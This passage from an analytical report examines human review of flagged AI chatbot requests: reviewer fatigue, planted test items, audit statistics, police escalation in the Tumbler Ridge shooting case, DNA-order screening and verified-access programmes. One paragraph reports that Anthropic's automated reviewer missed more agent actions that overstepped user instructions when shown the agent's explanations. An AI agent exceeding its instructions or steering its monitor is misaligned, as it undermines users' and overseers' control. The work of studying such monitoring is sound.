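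Some of the other evidence is less direct. One study found lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. That may mean they were thinking less about the essay, but writing an essay isn't supervising an agent, and lower connectivity during a task doesn't establish lasting harm. Developers' complaints that supervising agents is "stultifying" are a reason to take boredom seriously, though people who enjoy the work have less reason to write about it. Mitchell and colleagues call the feedback loop "potential", which seems right. They also note that developers increasingly train models on feedback from other models, and take this as a sign that human feedback can't be relied on to correct errors. But this shift would also weaken a loop that runs through human approval.

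One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned when to trust a search engine. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks permission to act while a plan with many steps is already under way. The agent's request is harder to judge, but that doesn't show that people can't adapt, and the users who interrupt more as they gain experience may already be adapting. Mitchell and colleagues are more convincing when they argue that better explanations won't solve the problem, because users seldom study explanations closely, and an explanation can be wrong or anchor the user's judgment.

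The claim applies differently to a laboratory's own reviewers. They judge requests all day, so they probably get better at it, but they may lose the expertise behind their judgements. A virologist who spends three years reading flagged questions and does no experiments will become less able to tell whether a troubleshooting step would work. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI. For the virologist, that could mean a part-time post at a university.

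### Reading violent and abusive material

The work can also distress reviewers, and rest that restores their concentration may not relieve that distress. A question about a failing virus culture is unlikely to upset anyone, but the same team may read threats to kill a partner, descriptions of child abuse, or conversations with someone planning suicide. Former Facebook moderators have sued the company, saying that such work gave them post-traumatic stress disorder.

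Better filtering helps with almost everything else, but it exposes each remaining reader to more harmful material. In the example of 10 million daily requests, the 140 readers needed for the first detector's flags would see 99 harmful requests a day between them, or fewer than one each. The four readers needed after the second model's check would see 94 of those 99, or more than 23 each, although their queue would be far shorter and their work probably more accurate.

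The company can rotate people out of the worst categories, limit the hours anyone spends on them, and let reviewers decline certain kinds of material without penalty. It can also have software summarise conversations so that nobody reads the most graphic passages unless a decision depends on them. However, relying on the software's account of what happened invites automation bias. A reasonable compromise would be to let reviewers keep a block based on a summary, but require them to read the original text before releasing a serious case or reporting someone to the police.

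Quality checks expose reviewers to more disturbing material. A second reader has to see the same threat, and an example of abuse planted as a test distresses a reviewer as much as a real one would. A company that doubles its checks on violent material therefore needs more reviewers to share the work, not just more hours from its current ones.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Researchers have tried many ways to stop people missing rare targets, and most have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several failures. In one, an eye tracker showed searchers which parts of the display they hadn't looked at, but this made no difference. Filming people improved detection overall but did not reduce the extra misses that came with rarity.

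Planting known targets works better. In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which had a T. For one block, the researchers added 50 displays and gave the right answer after each one, circling any T. For about half the students, all 50 had a T and were scattered through the block. The others saw the 50 in a single batch, with a T in only half of them. Both groups found more of the real targets than they did without the added displays, without noticeably more false alarms. In a later experiment with eye tracking, the share of real targets found rose from 68% to 76%.

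But when students had to look for both Ts and Os and the researchers planted only one of them, students got no better at detecting the other. Eye tracking showed that this was because they looked first at shapes resembling the planted target, rather than searching more of the display. A company that plants only virology questions should therefore not expect its reviewers to get better at spotting a plan to make a nerve agent. This also makes it hard to prepare reviewers for a kind of misuse nobody has seen yet.

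Planting on this scale also takes a lot of time. In the first experiment, the scattered plants made up one display in six. At that proportion, the four people who read 294 flagged requests a day would also have to read about 59 planted items, which would take five extra hours. A company that only wants to measure its reviewers' performance needs far fewer, since a hundred planted items over several months would give a useful estimate. Airports do something in between. Their software inserts fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real bags, notifies the screener immediately after a correct detection, and identifies screeners who need retraining.

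Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven remedies and only one worked, a burst of frequent targets with feedback, which also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

A second reader can catch harmful items that the first one misses. If each misses 30% of them and their mistakes are independent, both miss only 9%. In practice, both often miss the same item, and a second reader who sees the first one's decision may agree with it. Becker and colleagues report mixed results for double reading, with one study finding that it reduced misses of rare targets and another finding no such benefit. Double reading also doubles the workload, so a company might reserve it for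 severe cases that the first reader wants to release. The company should hide the first decision from the second reader.

Breaks are the best-supported remedy for attention that fades during a watch. The evidence includes Mackworth's half-hour rest and an early study, described by Klein and Feltmate, in which 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. Rotation between tasks should help for similar reasons, but the evidence is less direct, because moving from one queue of distressing conversations to another gives little rest. If 99 of every 100 flags in the queue are false, the remedy for alert fatigue is more accurate flags, since neither breaks nor rotation will do much about it.

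To limit anchoring, Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people record their own judgement before they see the machine's. This also leaves a record of how often the software changed someone's mind. But it takes extra time, and they warn that users may dislike systems that reduce over-reliance. With flagged requests, the reviewer also knows from the start that the software found each one suspicious. The company can hide the risk score and the suspected category, but to hide the flag itself it would have to mix in unflagged requests. That would expose more private conversations and make harmful items a smaller share of the queue, which could lead reviewers to miss more of them.

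Anthropic's automated reviewer offers some indirect support for withholding the machine's account. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its actions. When Anthropic added the explanations and results, the reviewer got worse at catching actions that overstepped the user's instructions. The company thinks this is partly because the agent's framing could influence the decision more. The test involved software, not people, but showing a human reviewer the command before the agent's reasons for it takes almost no extra effort.

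Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that tracking reviewers' behaviour is workplace surveillance, and that a measure can stop working once people know about it. For example, if managers treat fast decisions as a sign of carelessness, reviewers can leave an item open while they do something else.

### What 300 cleared items can establish

A company can check its reviewers' decisions by having someone re-read a random sample of the items they cleared. Suppose the auditor reads 300 and finds no harmful ones. If a share m of all cleared items were harmful, the chance of finding none in 300 would be

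(1 − m)^300

If 1% of cleared items were harmful, an auditor who read 300 of them, chosen at random, would have about a 5% chance of finding no harmful ones. So if the auditor finds none, the company can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of cleared items are harmful. (Dividing 3 by the sample size gives roughly the same limit.) At 5 minutes per item, the audit takes 25 hours. If the auditor finds one harmful item, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would require reading about 3,000 items without finding a harmful one, which takes 250 hours.

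The meaning of the 1% depends on the queue. The four reviewers with 294 flagged requests a day should clear about 200 and keep 94 blocked. If at most 1% of the requests they clear are harmful, they miss no more than about two of the 94, which is excellent.

Now suppose reviewers get everything the cheap detector flags, which is 10,099 requests a day, 99 of them harmful. If they approved every request without reading it, just under 1% of the approved requests would be harmful, and an audit of 300 would have about a 5% chance of finding no harmful ones. So a clean audit, which shows excellent work in the first queue, can't quite rule out, at 95% confidence, that reviewers in the second did no work. A company with such a queue should plant known harmful requests in it to measure directly how many the reviewers catch.

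The calculation also assumes that the sample is random and that the auditor never misses a harmful item. Reviewers shouldn't choose which of their decisions to submit, and the auditor shouldn't see their reasons first. The assumption about the auditor is harder to satisfy, because competent reviewers will leave very few harmful items among those they clear, and Wolfe's searchers missed 30% of their targets when targets were rare. An auditor with that miss rate who finds nothing in 300 items can conclude only that fewer than about 1.4% are harmful. The company can measure the auditor's own miss rate by planting a few known harmful items in the sample.

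## Escalation above the reviewer and the Tumbler Ridge case

Even with plenty of time, a reviewer will see a few flagged conversations that they shouldn't settle alone. Suppose a user describes killing his former partner and names the street where she lives. The reviewer can ban him within a minute, but a ban doesn't protect her. Telling the police might, but it also gives a private conversation to people who can arrest him, and he may have been writing a crime novel. Someone with more expertise and authority than a reviewer who spends 5 minutes on each item should decide whether to report him.

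### What each step of the ladder needs

OpenAI's April 2026 post on community safety describes two steps above the first reviewer. Staff investigate a limited number of cases in depth and rate the risk using structured criteria, with mental health and behavioural experts helping on difficult cases. If the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", the company notifies the police. Brian Fishman, OpenAI's head of strategic risks policy, has told a British public inquiry that experts on the legal team make these judgements, according to HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry*. The post mentions no role for the company's leaders, although they can presumably overrule their staff.

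Each step needs a threshold so that two reviewers who read the same threat respond the same way. It also needs a named person who decides, because a group can discuss a case at length without anyone taking responsibility for the decision.

A time limit matters just as much, and OpenAI's post gives none for any step. A threat against a named person might need a decision within an hour, while a vague fantasy could wait until the end of the week. The company also has to choose what happens when the limit passes. If the case stays where it is, the delay has the same effect as a decision not to tell the police. Automatically moving an overdue case up a step would avoid this without sending unread conversations to the police.

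Finally, the record of a case should show who decided at each step and who disagreed, and anyone who overrules a specialist should have to write down why. Otherwise nobody can later tell a considered refusal from a forgotten case.

The British inquiry into the murder of three girls in Southport in July 2024 shows what happens without these things. Its first report dealt with the public agencies that already knew the killer. The Home Office's *The Southport Inquiry* (2026), a statement to Parliament, lists five police visits to his home and three referrals to Prevent, the government's anti-terrorism programme. Thresholds were unclear and staff applied them inconsistently. Nobody was clear who was in charge, and staff judged each referral separately when they should have considered them together. These agencies had many more powers than an AI company has, but a reviewer who sees only today's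 flag can make the same mistake.

### June 2025 to February 2026

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account for violent content. People reviewed the account to decide whether its owner had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI shut the account but did not tell the police.

On 10 February 2026 the account's owner, who was 18, killed her mother and brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small mining town in British Columbia. She then killed five children and a staff member at the local secondary school before killing herself. According to the B.C. government (2026), 27 people were wounded.

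OpenAI explained its decision most fully in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, sent 16 days after the shooting. In it O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, also disclosed that the shooter had a second account. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who return, but it found this account only after the shooter's name became public, and then passed it to the police. The letter doesn't state when the account was created, but BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police* reports that the shooter created it after the ban.

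Much of what people believe about the case comes from other sources. The Wall Street Journal reported on discussions inside the company. Victims' families made further claims in lawsuits, which Michigan Public (2026) and Gulf News' *British Columbia sues OpenAI over Canada school shooting* describe.

| | OpenAI's statements | Press reports and lawsuits |
|---|---|---|
| The flag | Its system detected the account and people reviewed it | Lawsuits: the flag was for "gun violence activity and planning" |
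| The discussion | Reviewers considered a police referral | Wall Street Journal: about a dozen employees discussed the account |
| The advice | The letter does not describe it | Lawsuits: the safety team urged management to tell the police, and leaders chose only to close the account |
| The reason | Staff saw no "credible and imminent planning" | Lawsuits: "reporting one case would mean reporting thousands" |
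| The second account | OpenAI found it after the shooting | Lawsuits: OpenAI failed to act on it, and tells people it has banned how to return |

The most serious dispute is over what the safety team advised. If the team recommended a referral and leaders refused, the early stages of escalation worked and the final one failed. If reviewers thought the case did not meet the threshold for referral, the threshold was the problem. Better training for reviewers would not have helped in either case.

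No court has tested any of the allegations. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026), a commentator's analysis of the province's later lawsuit, notes that British Columbia plans to amend its complaint once it obtains the chat logs. Provincial officials had asked to see the conversations and OpenAI refused, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*. So the public can't judge whether the June conversations looked like a plan, and anyone who reads them now will be influenced by knowing what happened later.

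### Credible but not imminent

About eight months passed between the ban and the shooting. OpenAI may have been right in June that no attack was imminent, but still wrong not to tell anyone. A test that requires imminence excludes early cases, when police, doctors or relatives have the most time to intervene.

The ban also ended the conversation in which OpenAI might have seen the danger grow. Banning someone who needs a chatbot's help with a virus culture removes something the plan depends on, but a person with a gun may need no help, so a ban prevents very little. If the user then opens a second account that nobody connects with the first, a new reviewer won't know the history. A company that bans someone for planning violence but decides against a referral could at least set a date to review the case again and check for new accounts.

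O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun refining its referral criteria with outside experts "several months ago", and that under the revised protocol it would refer the June account to the police. That suggests at least some of the changes came before the shooting. Global News asked OpenAI exactly when it made them but got no answer. If the new criteria were in force by January, applying them to accounts OpenAI had already banned could have given it another chance to refer the case in time. But O'Leary also credits "continued learnings", which may include lessons from the shooting itself, so the January version might have missed the account too.

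The Canadian government asked for this kind of second look. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that Solomon wanted the company to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year and consider referring it to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). Reassessing every flagged message would take an enormous amount of work, most of it on false positives. Reassessing only the cases that had reached an in-depth investigation but fallen short of the threshold for referral would take much less work and would probably find most of what matters. Any company that lowers its threshold should reassess such cases, which it can do only if it kept a record of them.

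### What OpenAI and Canada changed

Under the rule OpenAI described in an earlier post, *Helping people when they need it most*, reviewers who found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others" might refer the case to the police. OpenAI still refers to imminent and credible risk in its revised protocol, but it no longer expects the user to have discussed a target, a method and a time. The change is sensible because people who plan violence have no reason to give a chatbot all three. It also leaves more to judgement, which makes it harder for an outsider to check whether staff apply the rule consistently.

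O'Leary promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks on the automated systems' thresholds. The direct contact matters because a reviewer in San Francisco handling a threat from a town of a few thousand people in another country needs to know whom to call.

Two days before her letter, Canadian ministers met OpenAI in Ottawa and told it to change its protocols quickly or they would legislate, using two planned bills on privacy and online harms, The Logic reported. By April, Canada's AI safety institute had access to all of OpenAI's protocols and was writing a report, according to meadowlakeNOW's *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). The B.C. government asked for national standards with clear reporting thresholds for every AI company.

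CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic that works on technology policy, points out that restricting who may use chatbots would leave the main gap open, because companies would still lack guidance on what to do when they detect alarming behaviour. CIPPIC also describes talks about having Canadian experts assess flagged conversations and decide whether the police should know. That would take the decision away from people with a commercial interest in it, but it would also let more strangers read private conversations and would add a step to a process in which hours can matter.

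On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made over 200 police referrals in the third quarter of the year. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) notes that the company's post gives no breakdown by place or outcome and no figure for an earlier quarter. That is a little over two referrals a day, for a service that O'Leary says has hundreds of millions of users. This rate is hard to reconcile with the fear, which the families' lawyers attribute to OpenAI, that one report would lead to thousands, since reaching even 1,000 would take about 15 months. But nobody outside the company can tell whether the revised criteria raised the number or whether staff still apply them narrowly.

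OpenAI plans to publish its first safety report on the subject in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026. Readers will learn little from a count of referrals unless the report also includes how many cases were investigated in depth but not referred, how long decisions took, and how often police found a real danger.

### Does a company have a duty to warn?

British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a federal court in California on 21 September 2026. Sharma counted it as the 38th Tumbler Ridge case in that court, after seven family lawsuits in April and thirty more on 2 September. The main accusation in the 2 September lawsuits is in the title of OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). The province wants to recover public costs such as policing, trauma care and a new school. It relies on common law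 rather than a special statute like the ones it used against tobacco and opioid companies.

The central claim rests on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 case in which California's Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist whose patient is dangerous can have a duty to protect the intended victim. No court has applied that duty to an AI company. The analogy is strongest at the highest level of escalation, where trained people have read the conversation and considered what its author might do. It is weaker in that a therapist knows the patient and has a professional relationship with them, while an AI company can have hundreds of millions of users.

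OpenAI has not yet answered the substance of the claims. It has asked the court to dismiss the family lawsuits, arguing that the cases belong in British Columbia, where damages would probably be much smaller, according to Gulf News. The province's attorney general replies that the decision not to report "happened in California". In April, Altman apologised in a public letter for not alerting the police, but the apology is not an admission that the law required a report.

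A duty that depends on what reviewers knew could discourage companies from reviewing carefully, because a record of reviewers' doubts gives plaintiffs evidence, while a company that never looks can claim it knew nothing. The province also claims that OpenAI publicly undertook to detect and refer threats and then did so carelessly. If that claim succeeds, lawyers may advise other companies to promise less. Legislation could avoid both problems by requiring companies to review serious flags, keep records and report what they find.

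### How low should the threshold be?

The province's complaint makes the case for a lower threshold, asserting that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy," and OpenAI now agrees that it would make the call. Referrals can also work. In September 2026 the FBI acted on one from OpenAI about a former Goldman Sachs analyst who had allegedly used ChatGPT to threaten to kill his ex-girlfriend, and police arrested him, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Flags Former Goldman Sachs Analyst's ChatGPT Murder Threats* (2026). However, an explicit threat against a particular woman would probably meet a strict threshold too, so the arrest provides little evidence about a looser one.

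OpenAI says it is cautious to protect the privacy of the vast majority of users, who threaten nobody. *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026), a law professor's newspaper column, likewise favours making companies disclose how they handle such cases over making them report more users. Volume is also a problem. YouTube's head of UK public policy told the Southport Inquiry that the police would be "inundated" if the company reported all the hate speech it removes (LBC, *Police would be ‘inundated’ if YouTube reported all hate speech, inquiry hears*). The inquiry's barrister was openly sceptical. The comparison also fits chatbots poorly, because hate speech is far more common than apparent plans to shoot people, and nobody proposes that OpenAI report every rude message.

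Future attackers are so rare that most people in any large set of referrals will be false positives. Suppose OpenAI refers 200 people to the police, including two who would otherwise attack someone, and the police stop one of the two. They also investigate 198 people who would not have attacked anyone. Now suppose a lower threshold produces 2,000 referrals. The added cases have weaker evidence, so the number of real attackers only doubles, to four. If the police still stop half, they prevent one more attack and investigate 1,798 more people who would not have attacked anyone.

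Even with these invented numbers, the case for the strict threshold is weaker than it first seems. If each investigation costs $1,000, preventing the additional attack costs about $1.8 million, far less than governments usually consider worth spending to save one life. Investigating a non-attacker isn't always a mistake either, since some of these people will have committed a crime by making the threat and others will need help.

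The better arguments against a low threshold are that police visits can cause harm and that police time is limited. An officer who arrives expecting a gunman can hurt someone who was writing fiction, or whose brother typed the message as a joke. Someone could also type threats into another person's account to send the police to that person's door. If the additional attack prevented would have killed one person, a single death in those 1,798 extra investigations would cancel the benefit. With ten times as many referrals to investigate, police might stop only a quarter of the attackers referred to them instead of half, and would then prevent one attack, as before. The Southport killer came to official attention repeatedly, and it is not clear that more referrals would have helped.

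Users who expect the police to read their worst thoughts may also stop typing them, or switch to a model that runs on their own computer and sends no reports. The original chatbot then can't encourage them to seek help, and no reviewer sees the warning signs. Nobody seems to have measured how many users would do this, so the risk is a reason for caution but a weak reason to keep any particular threshold.

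A company can relax its requirement that a threat be imminent while still requiring it to be credible. Someone who has described a specific school and a grievance over several weeks is worth reporting even if the attack seems months away, whereas a single angry sentence threatening immediate violence is not, unless other evidence supports it. This change would most affect cases like the one in June 2025, and it would add fewer false alarms than relaxing both requirements. It would also suit biological threats, which take a long time to prepare and might never look imminent to a reviewer.

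Whatever the threshold for referral, OpenAI can limit what it sends to the police. They need enough to identify the person and judge the threat, and they can ask for more. Under its policy on government requests, OpenAI (2025) discloses user data in response to valid legal process, or when it believes in good faith that there is an emergency involving "a danger of death or serious physical injury". A short first referral, with the rest available on request, protects users' privacy better than sending the whole history at the start.

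### Telling a parent or a friend

OpenAI has been much less willing to call the police when the person at risk is the user. Its earlier post ruled out referring self-harm cases to the police because conversations with ChatGPT are so private. However, OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025) allows police involvement in rare cases of acute distress among users under 18.

More often, OpenAI would tell a parent. A parent whose account is linked to a teenager's can't read the teenager's conversations, but may get an alert by email, text message or push notification if both the system and trained reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) limits the alert to the information parents or emergency responders need to protect the teenager. In the April post, OpenAI also announced a "trusted contact", someone an adult user chooses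 in advance to receive such notifications.

The "possible signs" threshold for an alert is rightly far lower than the "imminent and credible risk" threshold for a police referral. A mistaken alert usually leads to an awkward conversation at home, while a mistaken referral can bring armed officers. Adults who name a trusted contact have also agreed to the arrangement beforehand, unlike with a police referral. However, an alert could make things worse for a teenager whose parent is causing the distress, and a person who has read the conversation is more likely to notice this than a classifier that only scores it for risk.

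That is a good reason to put a reviewer before the alert, but review takes time that a suicidal teenager may not have. In the earlier queue example, a reviewer who was busy 92% of the time left 37% of items undecided after an hour. The April post sets no target for how fast reviewers decide on an alert. In October 2026 the non-profit Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT's teen version often alerted parents late or not at all after conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, according to CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*. Slow reviewers could explain the late alerts, but the missing ones could equally be due to the software never flagging the conversations, which a time limit on reviewers would not fix.

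OpenAI could set a time limit of, say, 15 minutes for reviewing the most serious flags. If a flag was still unreviewed by then, the parent would receive a brief alert to check on their child, which would reveal nothing about the conversation. Some parents would worry for no reason, and a few teenagers would have alerts sent about them that a reviewer would have stopped. This seems worthwhile if most flags at that level are accurate, but only OpenAI has the figures to check.

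In July 2026, OpenAI began notifying parents when it deactivates a teenager's account for breaking its rules on violence, a change it developed with Moonshot, an organisation that works to prevent online violence, according to DonanımHaber's *ChatGPT'de şiddet ihlaline karşı OpenAI'dan ebeveynlere erken uyarı*. This alert can only follow the ban, so it may arrive later than a warning about distress. But someone who lives with the user learns of the danger just as OpenAI can no longer monitor it, even if the case doesn't meet the threshold for calling the police.

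## Lifting a block: evidence, appeals and verified users

A company that blocks millions of requests and accounts will block some legitimate users by mistake. To unblock one of them, a reviewer needs information the detector didn't have, because rereading the same words usually leads to the same decision. For the vaccine researcher, the missing fact might be that the virus in the failing culture is a weakened vaccine strain, or that the researcher works at an institute with permission to grow it.

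The value of such a fact depends on how easily a dishonest person could supply it. In the earlier example, 94 of the 294 requests flagged each day are harmful and 200 are harmless. Suppose the reviewer asks users to explain their purpose, and the users behind 180 of the harmless requests and 75 of the harmful ones describe legitimate research. Of the requests with a good explanation, 29% are still harmful, compared with 32% of all flagged requests. Now suppose the reviewer asks for confirmation from a biosafety officer, the person who oversees dangerous materials at a research institution. If users can get it for 140 of the harmless requests and two of the harmful ones, only about 1.4% of the confirmed requests are harmful.

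Sixty legitimate users lack the stronger proof, perhaps because they are students or work alone. They make up 39% of the 152 people without a confirmation. A missing document is therefore weak evidence of bad intent, and a reviewer should usually ask for another kind of proof before refusing.

Some users can't safely send their best evidence. OpenAI asks people who contest repeated blocks for a brief, redacted description of the task and tells them to leave out proprietary data. That is sensible for a support message, but a biologist's unpublished results may be the evidence that would convince an expert.

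The reviewer also needs the authority to lift the block. If OpenAI has blocked an end user's safety identifier, good evidence won't help them, because OpenAI cannot currently unblock it.

### How a DNA supplier clears an order

Companies that make synthetic DNA have been clearing flagged orders by hand for years. If the vaccine researcher orders a piece of the virus's genetic code, software compares the order with a public database of known sequences. If the closest match comes from a harmful pathogen, the company's bioinformatics experts review the order, according to the Institute for Progress' *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis*.

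The expert checks the sequence first, because dangerous viruses share genes with harmless relatives and a fragment of a dangerous one may do nothing by itself. Under the previous US framework, suppliers could exempt sequences that met the definition of a sequence of concern but posed no known risk, according to a guide from the Center for Health Security (2025). The expert may be able to clear the researcher's order at this point without contacting anyone.

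If the concern remains, the supplier checks the customer. *AI-Assisted Customer Screening for DNA Synthesis Orders* (2026), a blog summary of a preprint by Acelas and colleagues, lists the evidence: institutional affiliation, email domain, sanctions lists, and relevant publications or patents. The supplier then fulfils, delays or rejects the order, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. US guidance has advised suppliers to report suspicious orders to the FBI, although no law required them to when the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (2024) reviewed the system.

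A hold works better here than it does for a chatbot. The supplier knows the customer's name and delivery address, and the DNA can do no harm until it ships. Manufacturing takes time anyway, so an hour-long check may not delay delivery. In the earlier formula for when a hold is worthwhile, the harm averted is large and the harm from delay is small.

Acelas and colleagues estimate that a manual customer check costs $14.04, which is about 16 minutes of work at their assumed wage of $54 an hour. Checking a customer costs roughly ten times as much per order as screening the sequence.

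They also tested five language models on 41 customer profiles, each paired with a simulated order for a sequence of concern. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro with access to publication and sanctions databases, passed 90% of the checks, compared with about 80% for human screeners. AI assistance cut the total cost to $1.18 per customer, including a person's time reviewing the model's report.

Gathering the information cost an average of $0.23. If both figures describe the same checks, that left about $0.95 for human review, enough for roughly one minute. Acelas and colleagues want people to keep the final decision, but a reviewer who has a minute to read a tidy report probably won't notice what it omits. Models with access to specialised databases, for example, ran fewer web searches and missed patents and news articles. Error rates also varied by country. The checks missed more warning signs in the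 email domains of Chinese customers, who more often use personal addresses.

Few public figures show how often software flags DNA orders, so the total cost is uncertain. At $14.04 per flagged order, a flag rate of 1% would add 14 cents to the average cost of an order, and a rate of 10% would add $1.40. The rate may rise as screening extends to shorter sequences, which resemble unrelated ones more often. Screening under the previous US framework initially used stretches of 200 nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), whereas the new rules cover orders as short as 50.

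### The new US rules

US screening guidance began as voluntary advice in 2010, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). In April 2024 the White House issued a framework that made screening a condition of federal life sciences funding, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. An executive order in May 2025 called for a replacement, which arrived on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

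*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the security nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes a policy that requires recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. For any order that is at least 50 nucleotides long, suppliers have to use a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They also need to confirm who their customers are and keep records for at least eight years. Researchers can lose federal funding for up to five years for a violation, which can also count against their whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

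The policy also changes who is told about a flagged order. Screeners will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, while suppliers will report concerns they could not resolve. If screeners must report every match, investigators will receive many orders that an expert would have cleared in minutes. How many they receive will depend largely on the procedures NIST writes.

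Benchtop synthesizers, which print DNA in a customer's own laboratory, face the strictest rules. New machines must block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, except for limited offline use. A researcher whose sequence is an ambiguous match may therefore have to wait for an expert elsewhere to review it.

王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, relays experts' reactions in the journal Science to new US rules on synthetic DNA. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomes the policy but warns that an attacker could order many short fragments from different suppliers and join them. Even a careful reviewer at each supplier would then see only a harmless piece. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the rules don't cover benchtop machines already in use. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts whether NIST will get the money for the work.

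Esvelt also expects a lot of extra work for institutions' biosafety officers. They are best placed to confirm that an order is legitimate, so a faster check at the supplier could just move the queue to the university.

The policy still does not cover privately funded buyers. *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026), a report that argues for mandatory screening, cites an expert estimate that 20% of synthetic DNA orders go unscreened. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to merge two pending bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, into a law that covers every supplier.

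### Checking people before they ask

Nearly all the DNA suppliers and customers Hovde and her colleagues interviewed said the biggest burden was uncertainty about what counts as good enough screening. Scientists didn't know which sequences a supplier might flag, or which documents would then prove that an order was legitimate. Their report proposes sharing the government's list of institutions registered to work with dangerous pathogens, so that suppliers could exempt researchers who had already shown a legitimate need. It compares this to the faster airport security lane for travellers who have passed a background check.

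AI companies have started doing something similar for cybersecurity. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks, and later added tiers for users willing to verify more about themselves, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak.

Individual members of OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme must pass a government ID check and protect their accounts with a hardware-backed passkey, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Existing individual members had until 1 October 2026 to meet the new requirements, according to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting*. Organisations apply separately. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* lists the information the company may request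 from them, including their security capabilities, the defensive work they plan and the workspace they will use. Approval isn't automatic, and OpenAI considers, among other factors, whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more widely.

Approved users get fewer refusals on security work that can serve both attack and defence. They turn on these looser safeguards for individual requests, with a toggle in the Codex app or a setting in the API. With GPT-6.1 Terra, a request without the setting gets the standard safeguards, so an approved developer's routine work doesn't run under looser rules by accident.

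Verification can save reviewers a lot of time because it replaces repeated reviews of a person's requests with a single check. If checking a person takes 16 minutes, as in the DNA study, and reading a flagged request takes 5, the check saves time overall by the fourth flag. Suppose that half of the 200 harmless requests in the daily queue come from people the company can verify, and that their requests no longer need review. The queue falls from 294 to 194, reading time falls from 24.5 hours to about 16, and precision rises from 32% to 48%. Reviewers might also miss fewer harmful requests, since people are better at finding targets when they are less rare.

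The saving in review time depends on verified people being harmless and keeping control of their accounts. A stolen account with reduced refusals is more useful to an attacker than an ordinary one, which is why the hardware key matters. But a key can't stop an approved employee who decides to break into a former employer's network. The ID check confirms who someone is, but not whether a penetration tester has the right to attack a particular system. That depends on the client's permission, which changes from job to job.

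OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that these measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and says that OpenAI also relies on other safeguards. The company should therefore keep monitoring verified accounts, and perhaps ask for proof of the client's permission before the riskiest work. If monitoring leads to a ban, the ban is also harder to evade because the company knows the user's legal identity.

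Legitimate users can also fail to qualify. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a self-described security researcher reports passing the identity check but still being told that their identity could not be verified or their account was ineligible. Support staff reportedly had no way to escalate the case. The researcher also writes that Anthropic's equivalent programme had verified them instantly. This account is unconfirmed, and OpenAI may have had a reason it didn't disclose, but applicants who don't know which requirement they failed can't supply better evidence.

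For biology, OpenAI invites applications for verified access from eligible researchers at approved organisations. A vaccine researcher at a tiny start-up might find it harder to get in than an equally skilled one at a large institute. If verified access becomes the normal route for legitimate work, companies may feel freer to tighten the blocks on everyone else, which would make exclusion more harmful to legitimate researchers who can't get verified.

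### What Anthropic's appeal figures show

Most people who lose an account were not previously verified, so they must appeal. Anthropic (2026) reports that from January to June 2026 it banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. Anthropic (2025) published the same types of figures for the second half of 2024, and its later updates cover the periods in between.

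| | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Overturned per appeal | Overturned per ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–Dec 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| Jan–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–Dec 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| Jan–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.4% |

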